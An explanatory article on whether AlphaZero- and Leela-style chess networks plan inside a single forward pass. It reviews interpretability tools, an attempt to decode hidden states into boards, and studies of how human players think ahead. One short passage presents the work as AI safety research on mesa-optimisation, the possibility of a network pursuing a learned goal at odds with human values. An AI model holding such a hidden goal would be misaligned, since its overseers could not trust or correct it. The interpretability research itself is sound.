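# Do game-playing networks such as AlphaZero plan in abstract terms, and can their plans be decoded into board positions?

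## How AlphaZero chooses a move, and where a hidden plan could be

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. In 2017 it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, without losing any. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The search plays out possible continuations, guided by the network.

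Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search to plan, but whether the network also plans within its layers is an open research question. One team tried to decode the layers of an AlphaZero-style chess network into chessboards and found no consistent valid boards. They suggested that the network may plan in strategic terms, such as attacking the kingside, which a board decoder cannot recover.

### From board to move

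The network receives the position as a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists what they contain. Twelve grids mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side. The grid for the pawns of the side to move, for example, holds a 1 wherever there is such a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Two more grids record whether the position has occurred before. The network gets these fourteen grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven grids carry castling rights, the side to move and two move counters.

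Twenty layers then transform the stack. Each layer puts out 256 numbers for every square, 16,384 in all, and these numbers (activations) are the network's hidden state at that layer. From the second layer on, a layer copies the numbers it received, adds a correction *g* that it computes from them, and sets anything negative to zero:

*h*(new) = ReLU( *h*(old) + *g*(*h*(old)) )

Two convolutions produce the correction. Each is a small filter that calculates a square's new values from that square and its immediate neighbours, so information about a rook on a1 needs seven convolutions, or about four layers, to reach h8.

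The last layer feeds two output heads. The policy head assigns a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves, 73 for each starting square, and the program discards the illegal ones. The value head outputs the expected result as a single number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). One run from input to these outputs is called a forward pass.

Before each move in a game, AlphaZero runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than just playing the move with the highest policy probability. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down a tree of continuations. At every step it favours moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, and have seldom been tried in earlier simulations. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value enters the averages of the moves that led there. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General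 Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. In match play it chose the move with the most visits. It searched about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its play depends heavily on how well the network picks out the moves worth examining.

Training feeds the search back into the network. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, with MCTS choosing every move. For each position it keeps **π**, the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and *z*, the final result of the game. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

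*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *v* is the value head's forecast and **p** the policy head's probabilities. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises a policy that differs from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Over 44 million games of chess the policy head learned to predict, from the position alone, where a search of 800 simulations would spend its visits. A better policy makes for a better search, which in turn gives the policy a better target.

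So the policy head learns to imitate the output of a planning procedure. This is the main reason to suspect that the network itself does some planning, but it isn't proof, because the loss depends only on how closely the prediction matches that output. A network could match it well by working out a few continuations internally, or by storing an enormous number of patterns about which moves a search tends to favor.

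### Two places for a plan

MCTS generates each position by applying the rules of chess, so every position in its tree is a legal board, and anyone can print and read the tree. A forward pass through the network builds no such tree, and nothing checks one layer's numbers for legality before the next layer uses them. If the network plans during a forward pass, it learned to do so in training, and nobody designed the format in which it represents those plans.

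Look-ahead means using information about particular future moves to choose the present one. Search means comparing several possible lines of play before choosing. Planning is the broader term for choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. A network could instead do none of these and rely on a heuristic that uses only the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give the example of a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, so a network could learn to favour their geometry without representing anything that happens afterwards. The researchers argue that the network looks ahead along a single line, but they leave open whether it compares lines, so their argument would not establish search even if it fully succeeded.

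An abstract plan fits these definitions less well because it sets an aim or a type of action but leaves the exact moves or positions open. A player who has decided to attack on the kingside is surely planning, but may not yet have a particular future move in mind.

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, White has a single winning move, knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving the rook from d4 to h4. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the checkmate is the 3rd move. The best sequence for both sides is called the principal variation. If a network chose the knight move in one forward pass by planning, what would its hidden state contain?

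A hidden plan could contain a future board, with the knight gone, the pawn on g6, the rook on h4, and every other piece unchanged. Or it could contain only the future move, recorded as a signal on h4 that a rook arrives there, without a second copy of the pieces that don't move. Or it might be only an aim, roughly "attack the king, even if it loses material", which raises the scores of aggressive moves near the king until the knight move scores highest. A decoder that looks for boards should find the first of these, but it could easily miss the second, and the third contains no board to find.

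In a forced checkmate, the aim and the moves are nearly the same, so this puzzle is a poor place to look for abstract plans. In quieter positions, a player can pursue the same aim through different moves. An attack on the king might begin with a pawn advance or a rook changing files, and the choice can stay open for many moves. A network could also represent a plan in more than one form at once, for example as both an aim and a sequence of moves.

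### Reading a hidden state

A board-state decoder is a model trained to turn a hidden state into a full arrangement of pieces. It always outputs a board, whatever the hidden state contains.

A probe is a smaller model trained to predict one specified property. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero for concepts, meaning properties of a position such as king safety or the mobility of the pieces. Each probe was little more than a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations at one layer, and its accuracy on fresh positions measured how easily the concept could be read from that layer. They also trained probes on the raw input for comparison, because every layer is computed from the input and so can't add information about the position. If a probe does better on an inner layer than on the input, the network has made the concept easier to read.

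The logit lens needs no extra model. It takes the hidden state at an inner layer, skips the remaining layers and feeds the state to the network's own output head. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the method to Leela Chess Zero, the open engine described below, and obtained a full set of move probabilities after each layer. These probabilities are easy to read, but they cover only the present move, not the moves that should follow it.

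Decoders, probes and the logit lens read a network's hidden states without changing them. They can show that information is available there, but the network's output may well not depend on it. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses information in its hidden state. The researcher runs the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works. The researcher then copies part of the hidden state, such as the numbers for one square at one layer, from the altered run into the original one and lets the forward pass continue. If the winning move loses much of its probability, the output depended on something in the replaced numbers. Jenner and colleagues looked for alterations, such as one extra pawn, that disrupted the network's preferred move but barely affected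 a much weaker network, because a reaction to a change that any simple heuristic would register would not be evidence of look-ahead.

Ablation is a cruder method than patching. Researchers zero or remove a component, which can be as small as one connection between two squares, and measure how much worse the output gets. Damage almost anywhere can hurt a network, so the result of an ablation or a patch is meaningful only when compared with the same operation elsewhere in the network. Neither method reveals what the information was. Researchers still need a probe or something similar for that, and the more convincing studies combine both kinds of tool.

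### Why most of the work is on Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes it as a recreation of AlphaZero's approach with later improvements. Anyone can download Leela's networks, whereas the team that probed AlphaZero itself worked mostly at DeepMind and Google.

Leela's architecture also makes it attractive to study. Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues, and Cruz (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025) all study a Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It is a transformer, like today's language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board rather than pieces of words. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets any square use information from any other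 in a single step, whereas AlphaZero's convolutions pass information between neighbouring squares.

AlphaZero's hidden state also keeps the layout of the board, so the difference is partly one of degree. But Leela's policy head scores a move from the final numbers on just two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. If the network represents a future rook move to h4, the numbers on h4 are therefore the obvious place to look.

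This Leela network also learned differently, from MCTS games that an earlier network had produced rather than from its own. Its policy target was the search's visit counts, so it still imitates a search. The source of the games may matter little. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in early experiments for a newer transformer design, models reached virtually the same strength whether convolutional networks or transformers had generated the games. The original Leela network takes past positions as input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current board, because inventing plausible histories for altered boards would have been awkward. They report no loss of strength.

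Leela is therefore a good stand-in for AlphaZero as far as the training objective goes. But the two networks differ in architecture, size and strength, so a mechanism found in one may not exist in the other.

### How strong is a single forward pass?

The question of internal planning matters because these networks play well even without MCTS, and the newer ones play better. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament among networks with and without search, and Monroe and colleagues ran a similar one in 2026. Both used Elo ratings, on which a player with a 200-point lead scores about three points in four. Monroe and colleagues set their scale by assigning DeepMind's largest transformer its earlier rating of 2299. The networks were also tested on puzzles, where they had to find every move of the solution, choosing anew at each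 position.

| Network | How it chooses | Tournament | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy head, one pass | 2024 | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2024 | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela (T82) | policy head, one pass | 2024 | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela (T82) | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2024 | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer | one pass per legal move | 2024 | 2299 | 95.4% |
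| Leela-CNN (convolutional) | policy head, one pass | 2026 | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Leela-CF (transformer) | policy head, one pass | 2026 | 2374 | 93.5% |

The network in the look-ahead studies is called T82. Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, but the researchers who have studied its internals say it is a transformer.

These numbers convert only loosely to human ratings. DeepMind's transformer earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. It also needs a separate pass for each legal move, so the program around it looks one move ahead by listing the moves. Leela's policy head works without that step. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess bot that uses only a Leela policy network and has passed 2600, while Sandmann and colleagues got ratings between 2099 and 2306 for T82, depending on the time control.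 Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, call Leela's recent networks grandmaster-level even without search.

Memorised positions cannot explain much of this strength, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in the DeepMind study appeared in the training data. But strength alone does not show whether a network looks ahead internally or relies on a very large stock of good heuristics. The table also shows that T82 gains more than 550 points with 400 simulations, so whatever happens in its 15 layers falls well short of what MCTS adds. AlphaZero's own policy head solved barely more than half of the puzzles, and failing to find plans in a network of that strength would be less surprising than failing to find them in Leela-CF.

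## The experiment that tried to decode AlphaZero's plans into boards

*Visualizing neural network planning* describes an attempt to turn a chess network's layers into boards. Nevan Wichers, Victor Tao, Riccardo Volpato and Fazl Barez published it on May 9, 2024, on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. The same four wrote a paper, *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024), for a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract describes the decoding method and a success "on a simple task" but doesn't mention chess, so this account follows the post.

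The experiment was motivated by safety. Training can produce a network that itself runs some kind of optimisation towards a goal, which safety researchers call mesa-optimisation. Internal planning would be one form of it. If a network did plan, it would matter whether its goal agreed with human values, and seeing the states in its plans would help researchers find out.

### The assumption behind the method

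The method treats a network as three parts. An encoder turns the state of the environment, such as a board, into a hidden state. Middle layers transform the hidden state, and a last part computes the output. The researchers train a decoder to undo the encoder's work. If *x* is the starting board, *E* the encoder and *D* the decoder, training aims for

*D*(*E*(*x*)) ≈ *x*

They then apply the same *D* to the hidden states later in the network, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. This makes sense only if the network stores the states it considers in the same format as its encoded input. If it does, *D*(*h*₂) is the board the network is considering at that point. Otherwise, *D* still produces a board, but that board may be meaningless.

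Wichers and colleagues compare their method to the logit lens, but the logit lens assumes that inner layers already use the format of the last layer, while the board decoder assumes that they still use the format of the first.

The researchers thought the formats might differ a little. They couldn't correct for this by training the decoder on the right answers for the inner layers, because nobody knows which states a network is considering. Instead, they added an adversarial loss, a technique from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates examples and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, while the first learns to produce examples that the second classifies as real. Here the decoder is the generator, so the loss pushes it towards realistic boards even when the hidden state differs slightly from those it was trained on.

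The decoder may produce a realistic board that the hidden state doesn't contain, because the GAN loss rewards any convincing board. Testing whether this happens requires a task where the correct intermediate boards are known.

### The Game of Life test

Conway's Game of Life provides such a task. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) gives the rules as follows. A cell with exactly two live neighbours keeps its state, a cell with exactly three becomes or stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. For example, a row of three live cells becomes a column of three. The two end cells die because they have one live neighbour each, the middle cell survives because it has two, and the cells directly above and below the middle come alive because they have three.

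One step is easy to compute, but with each further step, a cell's state depends on a larger block of cells, from 3×3 after one step to 9×9 after four. To predict several steps ahead, a network has to learn an update rule and apply it repeatedly, computing the intermediate results internally.

Wichers and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict how many cells would be alive after a given number of steps. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every timestep to the result of the previous one. An encoder supplied the starting board, and a small counting network turned the LSTM's final output into a number. The researchers expected the LSTM to compute the intermediate boards, since it is hard to see how else it could get the count right. The test was harder than one where the network predicts the final board directly, because the task never required the LSTM to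 output a board.

The researchers made the test easier in another respect by also training the counting network to count the live cells in the starting board from the encoder's output. Because the same counter was used on both the first and the last hidden state, training encouraged the network to keep the two in one format. This partly trained the researchers' central assumption into the network. The decoder, however, was trained to reconstruct only starting boards, not later ones.

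After training, they passed the LSTM's output at each timestep to the decoder and measured the correlation between the decoded boards and the true ones, including the final board but not the starting one. They trained each configuration several times from different random seeds. The table gives the mean correlation for each configuration, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Steps of the Game of Life | LSTM with 2 timesteps | LSTM with 3 timesteps | LSTM with 4 timesteps |
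|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.79 (8 runs) | 0.81 (5 runs) | 0.73 (9 runs) |
| 3 steps | 0.93 (7 runs) | 0.76 (8 runs) | 0.76 (4 runs) |
| 4 steps | not reported | 0.86 (3 runs) | not reported |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. For example, suppose a board of 100 cells has 30 alive, and the decoder also marks 30 as alive. A correlation of 0.8 then means the decoder gets about eight cells wrong, missing four live ones and marking four dead ones as alive.

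A decoder that just copied the starting board would probably do far worse. If the starting boards are random and half full, the rules imply a correlation of only about 0.12 between the first board and the next. So the decoder seems to have recovered boards it had never learned to reconstruct, which is the strongest evidence in the post that the method can work.

The table gives weaker evidence about which configurations work best. The two highest scores, 0.93 and 0.86, came from the LSTMs with fewer timesteps than the game has steps. The post doesn't explain why, or how it pairs decoded boards with true ones when there are more of one than the other. An LSTM might skip a step of the game or represent the same step twice. In the post's illustrated example, which has a correlation of 0.87, the first two decoded boards after the start both closely match the second true board, and the last decoded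 board partly matches the final one. If the score compares each decoded board with the true board it matches best, an LSTM with fewer timesteps may score higher because it has fewer boards to get right. The ranking could also be noise, since each configuration had only three to nine runs and the post gives no measure of their spread.

The scores also mix intermediate boards with final ones. The intermediate boards matter for finding hidden plans, but the shared counter encouraged a readable final board, so a high average could come mostly from the final boards. The illustrated example is some evidence against this, because its intermediate board came out better than its final one, but it is only one example.

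The researchers also ran the experiment without the GAN loss. Many decoded cells came out somewhere between alive and dead, so the loss helped by making the decoder output cells that were clearly one or the other.

The post acknowledges that none of this involved planning. The Game of Life has no players, and each board has exactly one successor. The LSTM had to compute a single chain of future states, and the decoder could recover much of it. A planner has to represent futures that depend on its own choice, and if it compares several lines of play, most of those futures will never happen.

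### The chess test

For chess, Wichers and colleagues took an existing AlphaZero-style network with a policy head and a value head, and left its weights unchanged. They trained the decoder to reproduce the current board from the output of the first convolutional layer. They also trained it to use the output of the last layer before the two heads split to produce the board after the network's predicted move. They then applied the decoder to the layers in between.

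With both ends fixed in this way, the hope was that the middle layers would decode to the boards the network considers before choosing a move. In the earlier checkmate puzzle, one layer might have decoded to the board after the knight move, and another to the final checkmate.

Without the GAN loss, the decoder often produced something close to the current position, with pieces added or removed apparently at random. In one of the post's examples, a rook disappears and a queen appears. Some layers decoded to valid queen moves, but not consistently. Adding the GAN loss, which had sharpened the Game of Life boards, made no noticeable difference.

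The queen moves are the only positive sign, and they are hard to interpret. A queen in the centre of an empty board can reach 27 of the other 63 squares, so a decoder that moved it at random would often produce a valid move. Other pieces block some of those squares in a real game, but a random queen move would still be far more likely to be valid than a random knight or king move. To tell whether the result is more than chance, one would need to know how often the decoded moves were valid and how often random changes to the board would produce valid moves.

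Even if the decoded boards reliably showed valid queen moves, they would be ambiguous evidence of planning, because the decoder had learned to show the board after the network's chosen move. If a late layer decodes to that board, the network may just have settled on the move by then. That isn't evidence of planning, and the logit lens detects it more directly. A board with a different first move might be a sign that the network considers alternatives, and a board that includes the right 2nd or 3rd move would be evidence of look-ahead. The post doesn't sort its queen moves into these three cases.

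The post also gives no numbers for chess. It omits the success rate, the number of positions tested, and the decoder's accuracy on the two layers where it was trained. That accuracy would have been especially useful, because if the decoder often got the board wrong at the final shared layer, where it had the correct answers to learn from, we could learn little about the network from its errors in the middle layers. The post doesn't report the network's playing strength either, and there is less reason to expect a plan in a weak network.

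Chess also needs a more accurate decoder than the Game of Life does. An ordinary move changes two of the 64 squares. A decoder that got eight percent of the squares wrong, as in the example above, would make about five errors per board, enough to hide the move. The comparison is rough, because a chess decoder has to choose among twelve kinds of piece and an empty square, and will make different mistakes. But a correlation that looks impressive in the Game of Life could be useless for reading a chess plan.

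### The missing control

The Game of Life test was meant to show that the method works before the researchers tried it on a harder case. It shows this only for networks similar to that LSTM, which used the same weights at every step and was trained with an incentive to keep its first and last hidden states in the same format. The chess network has different weights in every layer, and its training included no such incentive.

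The layers of an AlphaZero-style network may still share a common format, since each layer mostly copies the numbers it receives and adds a correction. That may be why so many of the decoded boards resembled the current position. But the network could use a different format for future boards.

A proper control would have been a chess network with a known internal plan. For example, the researchers could have trained a network with an extra output that predicts the position two moves later, so that some of its layers had to carry information about that position. If the decoder had recovered the future board from those layers, its failure on the ordinary network would have been stronger evidence that the ordinary network had no such plan. A failure on the control network too would have shown that the method was at fault.

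Work on MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, offers something close to such a control. MuZero runs its tree search on hidden states instead of real boards. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* applies a decoder to these hidden states. Researchers know which sequence of moves each one stands for, so they can compare the decoded position with the one those moves produce.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays it. They found that the network's plan consists of the direction a box will move from each square if it reaches that square. The plan is specific, and the researchers know where it is stored, but it contains no picture of a future board, so a decoder built like the one for chess could easily fail on it.

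### The authors' explanation

Wichers and colleagues say their chess result could mean either that the network does no search or that it does and their technique failed to find it. They lean towards the second explanation. They think networks probably plan with a higher-level representation than that of their input. The input has to include the exact square of every piece, because the right move can depend on it, but a plan can leave out most of that detail.

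They suggest that a chess network might plan in terms of objectives such as "attack the kingside" or "develop the queen", much as a person planning a day thinks of steps like "make breakfast" and "drive to work" without imagining the kitchen or the road in enough detail to reconstruct the view. They therefore doubt that the technique, as it stands, will reveal planning in real networks, and ask readers for ways to detect more abstract plans.

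The explanation fits the result, but the experiment didn't test it. The post doesn't measure whether the network represents a kingside attack, or whether such a representation affects its choice of move. A network that never planned could have produced the same jumbled boards.

The decoder assumed that plans are boards in the same format as the input. If that is wrong, plans could be abstract, but they could also be specific future moves stored without a board, like the rook's arrival on h4 in the checkmate puzzle. The Sokoban network shows that this can happen in practice.

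The analogy with planning a day suits quiet positions better than forced checkmates. A plan for the day can still work after a surprise, since someone who finds no bread can eat something else and still drive to work. But a forced checkmate may fail if one pawn is on a different square, so a network that had left the pawn out of its plan would need to recover that detail before choosing a move.

Chess players seem to think both in abstract terms and in concrete positions. According to *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), a university blog post that predates the experiment, experts develop an abstract representation of the board in which they may ignore fine details. The experiment's paper proposes something similar for networks. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a response to the look-ahead paper by Jenner and colleagues, describes what players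 call calculation, in which they carry out moves in their minds, then observe and evaluate the resulting position. A network that calculated this way would need some record of that position, so it would make sense to try a board decoder.

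## How human chess players think ahead

To support their explanation, Wichers and colleagues argued that people plan in broad steps, so a network might too. Psychologists have studied chess players' thinking since the 1890s, so the claim about people can be checked, at least for chess. It is about half right, because strong players do think about aims, but they also work through concrete sequences of moves and keep very accurate track of the pieces.

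### Thinking aloud

Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and international chess player, showed an unfamiliar position from a real game to players ranging from amateurs to two world champions. He asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament, while thinking aloud. The masters chose better moves than the weaker players but didn't calculate deeper, though he writes in *Thought and choice in chess* (de Groot, 1978) that he had expected both.

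In 1986, the psychologist Fernand Gobet repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players and the position de Groot had used most. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), he counted every position each player mentioned and graded the chosen moves from 0 (losing) to 5 (winning). The table gives averages for his four groups and de Groot's two largest. Depth is the number of moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move.

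| Players | Number | First moves considered | Positions considered | Average depth | Deepest line | Quality of chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Groot's grandmasters | 5 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| de Groot's experts | 5 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Swiss masters (Elo 2200–2450) | 12 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Swiss experts (2000–2200) | 12 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
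| Swiss class A (1800–2000) | 12 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Swiss class B (1600–1800) | 12 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 |

The grandmasters De Groot studied considered hardly more positions than the experts did, yet chose far better moves. They looked at about 35 positions in ten minutes, whereas AlphaZero used 800 simulations for each move in training. Playing well with so little search requires a very good sense of which lines to examine.

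De Groot had only five players in a group, so he could easily have missed a real difference in depth. In Gobet's larger sample, average depth rose by about 0.6 moves for every 200 Elo points, although the length of the deepest line and the total number of positions didn't differ reliably between groups. The masters also considered about half as many first moves as the class A players, and they tended to go straight back to the same move and examine it further.

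Search explains only part of stronger players' advantage. Elo rating accounted for 29.2% of the variation in the quality of the moves players chose. After Gobet controlled for the depth and amount of search, rating still accounted for 17.6%. He thinks pattern recognition probably explains much of the remainder, but he didn't measure it directly.

Calculating further ahead can even be a sign of weakness. The deepest line in the Swiss study, 23 moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that he kept going because he couldn't judge the positions along the way, and stopped only when he reached a very simple endgame.

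### One player's thirteen minutes

These averages don't show what the players were trying to achieve. De Groot divided their thinking into four phases, which the Chessprogramming wiki lists as orientation, exploration, investigation and proof. A player first forms a rough judgment of the position, then samples some lines, examines the best candidates closely, and finally tries to confirm the choice. On this account, broad ideas come before calculation, but a transcript that Gobet prints in full is less orderly.

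The player, a 24-year-old with the white pieces, had a rating of 2001, at the bottom of the expert group. For two minutes he talked mostly about general features of the position, such as his isolated pawn and his well-placed knight on e5. He decided to avoid exchanges and attack on the kingside. This plan is almost exactly the kind of objective that Wichers and colleagues had in mind.

He spent the next eleven minutes mostly on particular moves. He made twelve separate starts, tried eight different first moves, and mentioned 52 positions, looking up to nine moves ahead. His aim affected what he looked at. For example, he liked moving the queen to d2 because it might lead to an exchange of pieces, followed by a knight on g4 and the queen on h6, close to Black's king.

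He then considered the queen move again, this time with a sensible reply for Black, and concluded that Black would get good play on the queenside. So he gave up the idea and changed his aim, advancing a pawn to b4 in the hope of playing on the queenside himself.

It was a poor choice, and Gobet rated it 1 out of 5. White could have won by taking the knight on d5 with the bishop, as 15 of the 48 players did. This player twice considered taking it with his own knight, and shortly before deciding he remarked that he saw no tactical move. His strategic thinking was reasonable enough, but he never considered the bishop capture.

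In Gobet's diagram of the queen line, Black misses three turns. The player imagined moving his queen to d2, skipped Black's reply, worked through some exchanges, and then brought his knight and queen towards the king while Black did nothing. Players often think this way to find out what they are threatening. The result is somewhere between an aim and a line of play, because it puts White's pieces on exact squares but omits some of Black's moves. Much of such a plan could still be drawn on a board, even though no legal game would follow that sequence.

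This transcript covers one player in one position, and he wasn't a master. But it is hard to explain if he was only calculating, or if he was planning without looking at positions.

### What players hold in mind

Strong chess players can accurately recall where the pieces are after a brief look, though one might expect them to be vague about this if they thought mainly in strategic terms. In 1944, de Groot tested four players of different strengths, including himself, on 14 positions from little-known master games. Each player saw a position for a few seconds and then reproduced it from memory. The grandmaster Max Euwe averaged 93%, de Groot, a master, 91%, an expert 70%, and a weaker club player 53%.

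Euwe saw one position, which had 22 pieces, for five seconds. At first he thought Black was in a terrible position under a strong attack. Then he counted the pieces, found that Black was two ahead, noticed a promising rook capture, and came to think that Black was winning. He also placed all 22 pieces correctly. The expert scored 16 points out of 22 and believed that material was equal, so he got the general character of the position wrong as well as the details.

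Euwe recovered the exact position partly by reasoning from his general impression of it. He remembered that Black's king was completely shut in, so there had to be a piece on a particular square beside it, and he worked out that this must be a knight.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that chess players reproduced real positions from memory better than positions with the pieces placed at random (reviewed in Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*). Chase and Simon proposed that players remember a position as a set of familiar patterns, or chunks. A castled king with its pawns could be one chunk, so the player needn't remember each piece separately.

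Gobet and Simon later extended the idea with templates, which are larger chunks with slots for details that vary. A template might fix the typical pawns of an opening and leave slots for the other pieces. It can also bring to mind a likely move, a plan or an evaluation. Templates can link to one another, so that the template for a typical middlegame position leads directly to one for a type of endgame that often follows. Gobet suggests that players can use these links to search "a more abstract space than the move space".

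This is probably the closest that chess psychology comes to an abstract plan. A player could think "this leads to a good endgame" without working out the twenty moves in between. But Gobet and Simon developed the theory mainly to explain memory experiments. Evidence that players remember positions this way doesn't yet show that they plan by jumping from one template to another.

Blindfold chess, in which the players never see the board, also provides evidence of what they hold in mind. In the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet sent chess players a questionnaire about it and invited several Paris masters to his laboratory. According to de Groot, nearly all of them described images without the colour or shape of the pieces, whereas Binet had expected to find extraordinary visual memory. One player drew his mental image with vague, incomplete squares and, in place of the pieces, lines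 showing where they could move. Another managed to picture a position in detail when Binet asked him to, but said that this would only tire him if he were playing six or eight games at once.

These reports seem to favour the hypothesis, since a decoder would find few pictures of pieces in such a mind. But a blindfold player still has to know where every piece is, and according to de Groot, any master can play at least four blindfold games at once. Someone could recover the whole position by asking the player about one square at a time, even if the player never had all of it in mind at once. De Groot says the player continually reconstructs the position, and he thinks this involves reasoning as well as memory.

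Binet's evidence shows that people can represent a position in a format that looks nothing like a board. It is much weaker evidence that they plan without positions. It also mostly concerns the current position in each game, and an imagined future position might well be less complete.

### Whether stronger players look further ahead

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that de Groot and Simon had underestimated the importance of search. He pointed to newer studies in which stronger players looked further ahead. In one, by Neil Charness in 1981, average search depth rose by about half a move for every 200 Elo points, close to Gobet's later result. But the best players in these studies were only experts, far below the grandmasters de Groot had studied.

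At the highest levels, the trend may reverse, with stronger players searching less. Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes for each of several tactical positions. Masters rated around 2200 considered 52 positions on average, while the international master and grandmaster in the study considered only 23 and did not look as far ahead. Gobet proposes that players first learn which moves go with which patterns, which makes their search faster and deeper, and later learn to evaluate more positions at sight, so they can stop sooner.

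Saariluoma also used positions with two ways to force checkmate, a short one and a longer but more familiar one. Masters usually chose the familiar one. They seem to have recalled a whole sequence of moves rather than searched for the best one. Such a plan can be completely concrete even if the player didn't calculate it on the spot.

Researchers have also studied how much skill remains when players have less time to search. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied a top grandmaster who played about half a dozen other grandmasters at once. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament, yet his rated skill was only slightly lower. They take this as evidence that skill depends more on recognition than on look-ahead. The result does seem to support that view, but a grandmaster can look at a few well-chosen lines very quickly, and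 nobody measured how many he looked at.

Other experiments suggest instead that experts depend more on search than novices do. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe studies in which players had to choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards, and both conditions harmed experts' play more than novices'. In their review, they treat the dispute as open and note that there is still no detailed theory of how people plan in chess.

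A simpler game makes the question easier to study. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing tokens on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game still has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) built a model of how people play it, which the review explains. The model first gives a position a value

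*V* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + noise

where each *f* counts a pattern on the board that could lead to four in a line, and each *w* is the weight of that pattern. It then builds a small tree. It tries some moves, evaluates the resulting positions, discards the poor ones, and extends the line that currently looks best for both sides. To imitate lapses of attention, it also ignores some patterns at random before each move.

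The researchers fitted this model to people's moves and found that it needed deeper trees to match stronger players, who also overlooked fewer patterns. This is good evidence that skill can involve looking further ahead, and it doesn't depend on what players say about their own thinking. But the researchers inferred the trees using a model that can plan only by trying out exact moves, so their results couldn't reveal an abstract plan.

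### Leaving things out

Like chess players, people planning other tasks simplify the problem first. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), whose work Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss, proposed that people build a reduced mental model of a task and plan within it. The best model is the one that best balances usefulness for choosing an action against complexity. Someone crossing a crowded room, for instance, can leave out the chairs along the far wall.

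This supports the idea that a plan can leave out most of a scene, but the details it keeps may still be quite concrete. The person crossing the room has to remember exactly where the nearest chair is. A good simplification of a forced checkmate would likewise keep any pawn that could spoil the mate, so the result might look like a board with pieces missing rather than a phrase such as "attack the king".

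People also divide tasks into stages. In one experiment that the review describes, participants made a series of choices, each of which led to a gain or a loss. They considered several branches, dropped those that looked bad, and broke the task into subtasks. The review places planning methods on a scale from imagining every step to making a single prediction that covers the whole future. Thinking in stages lies in between, as would a chess plan such as "get a rook to the open file, then attack the king".

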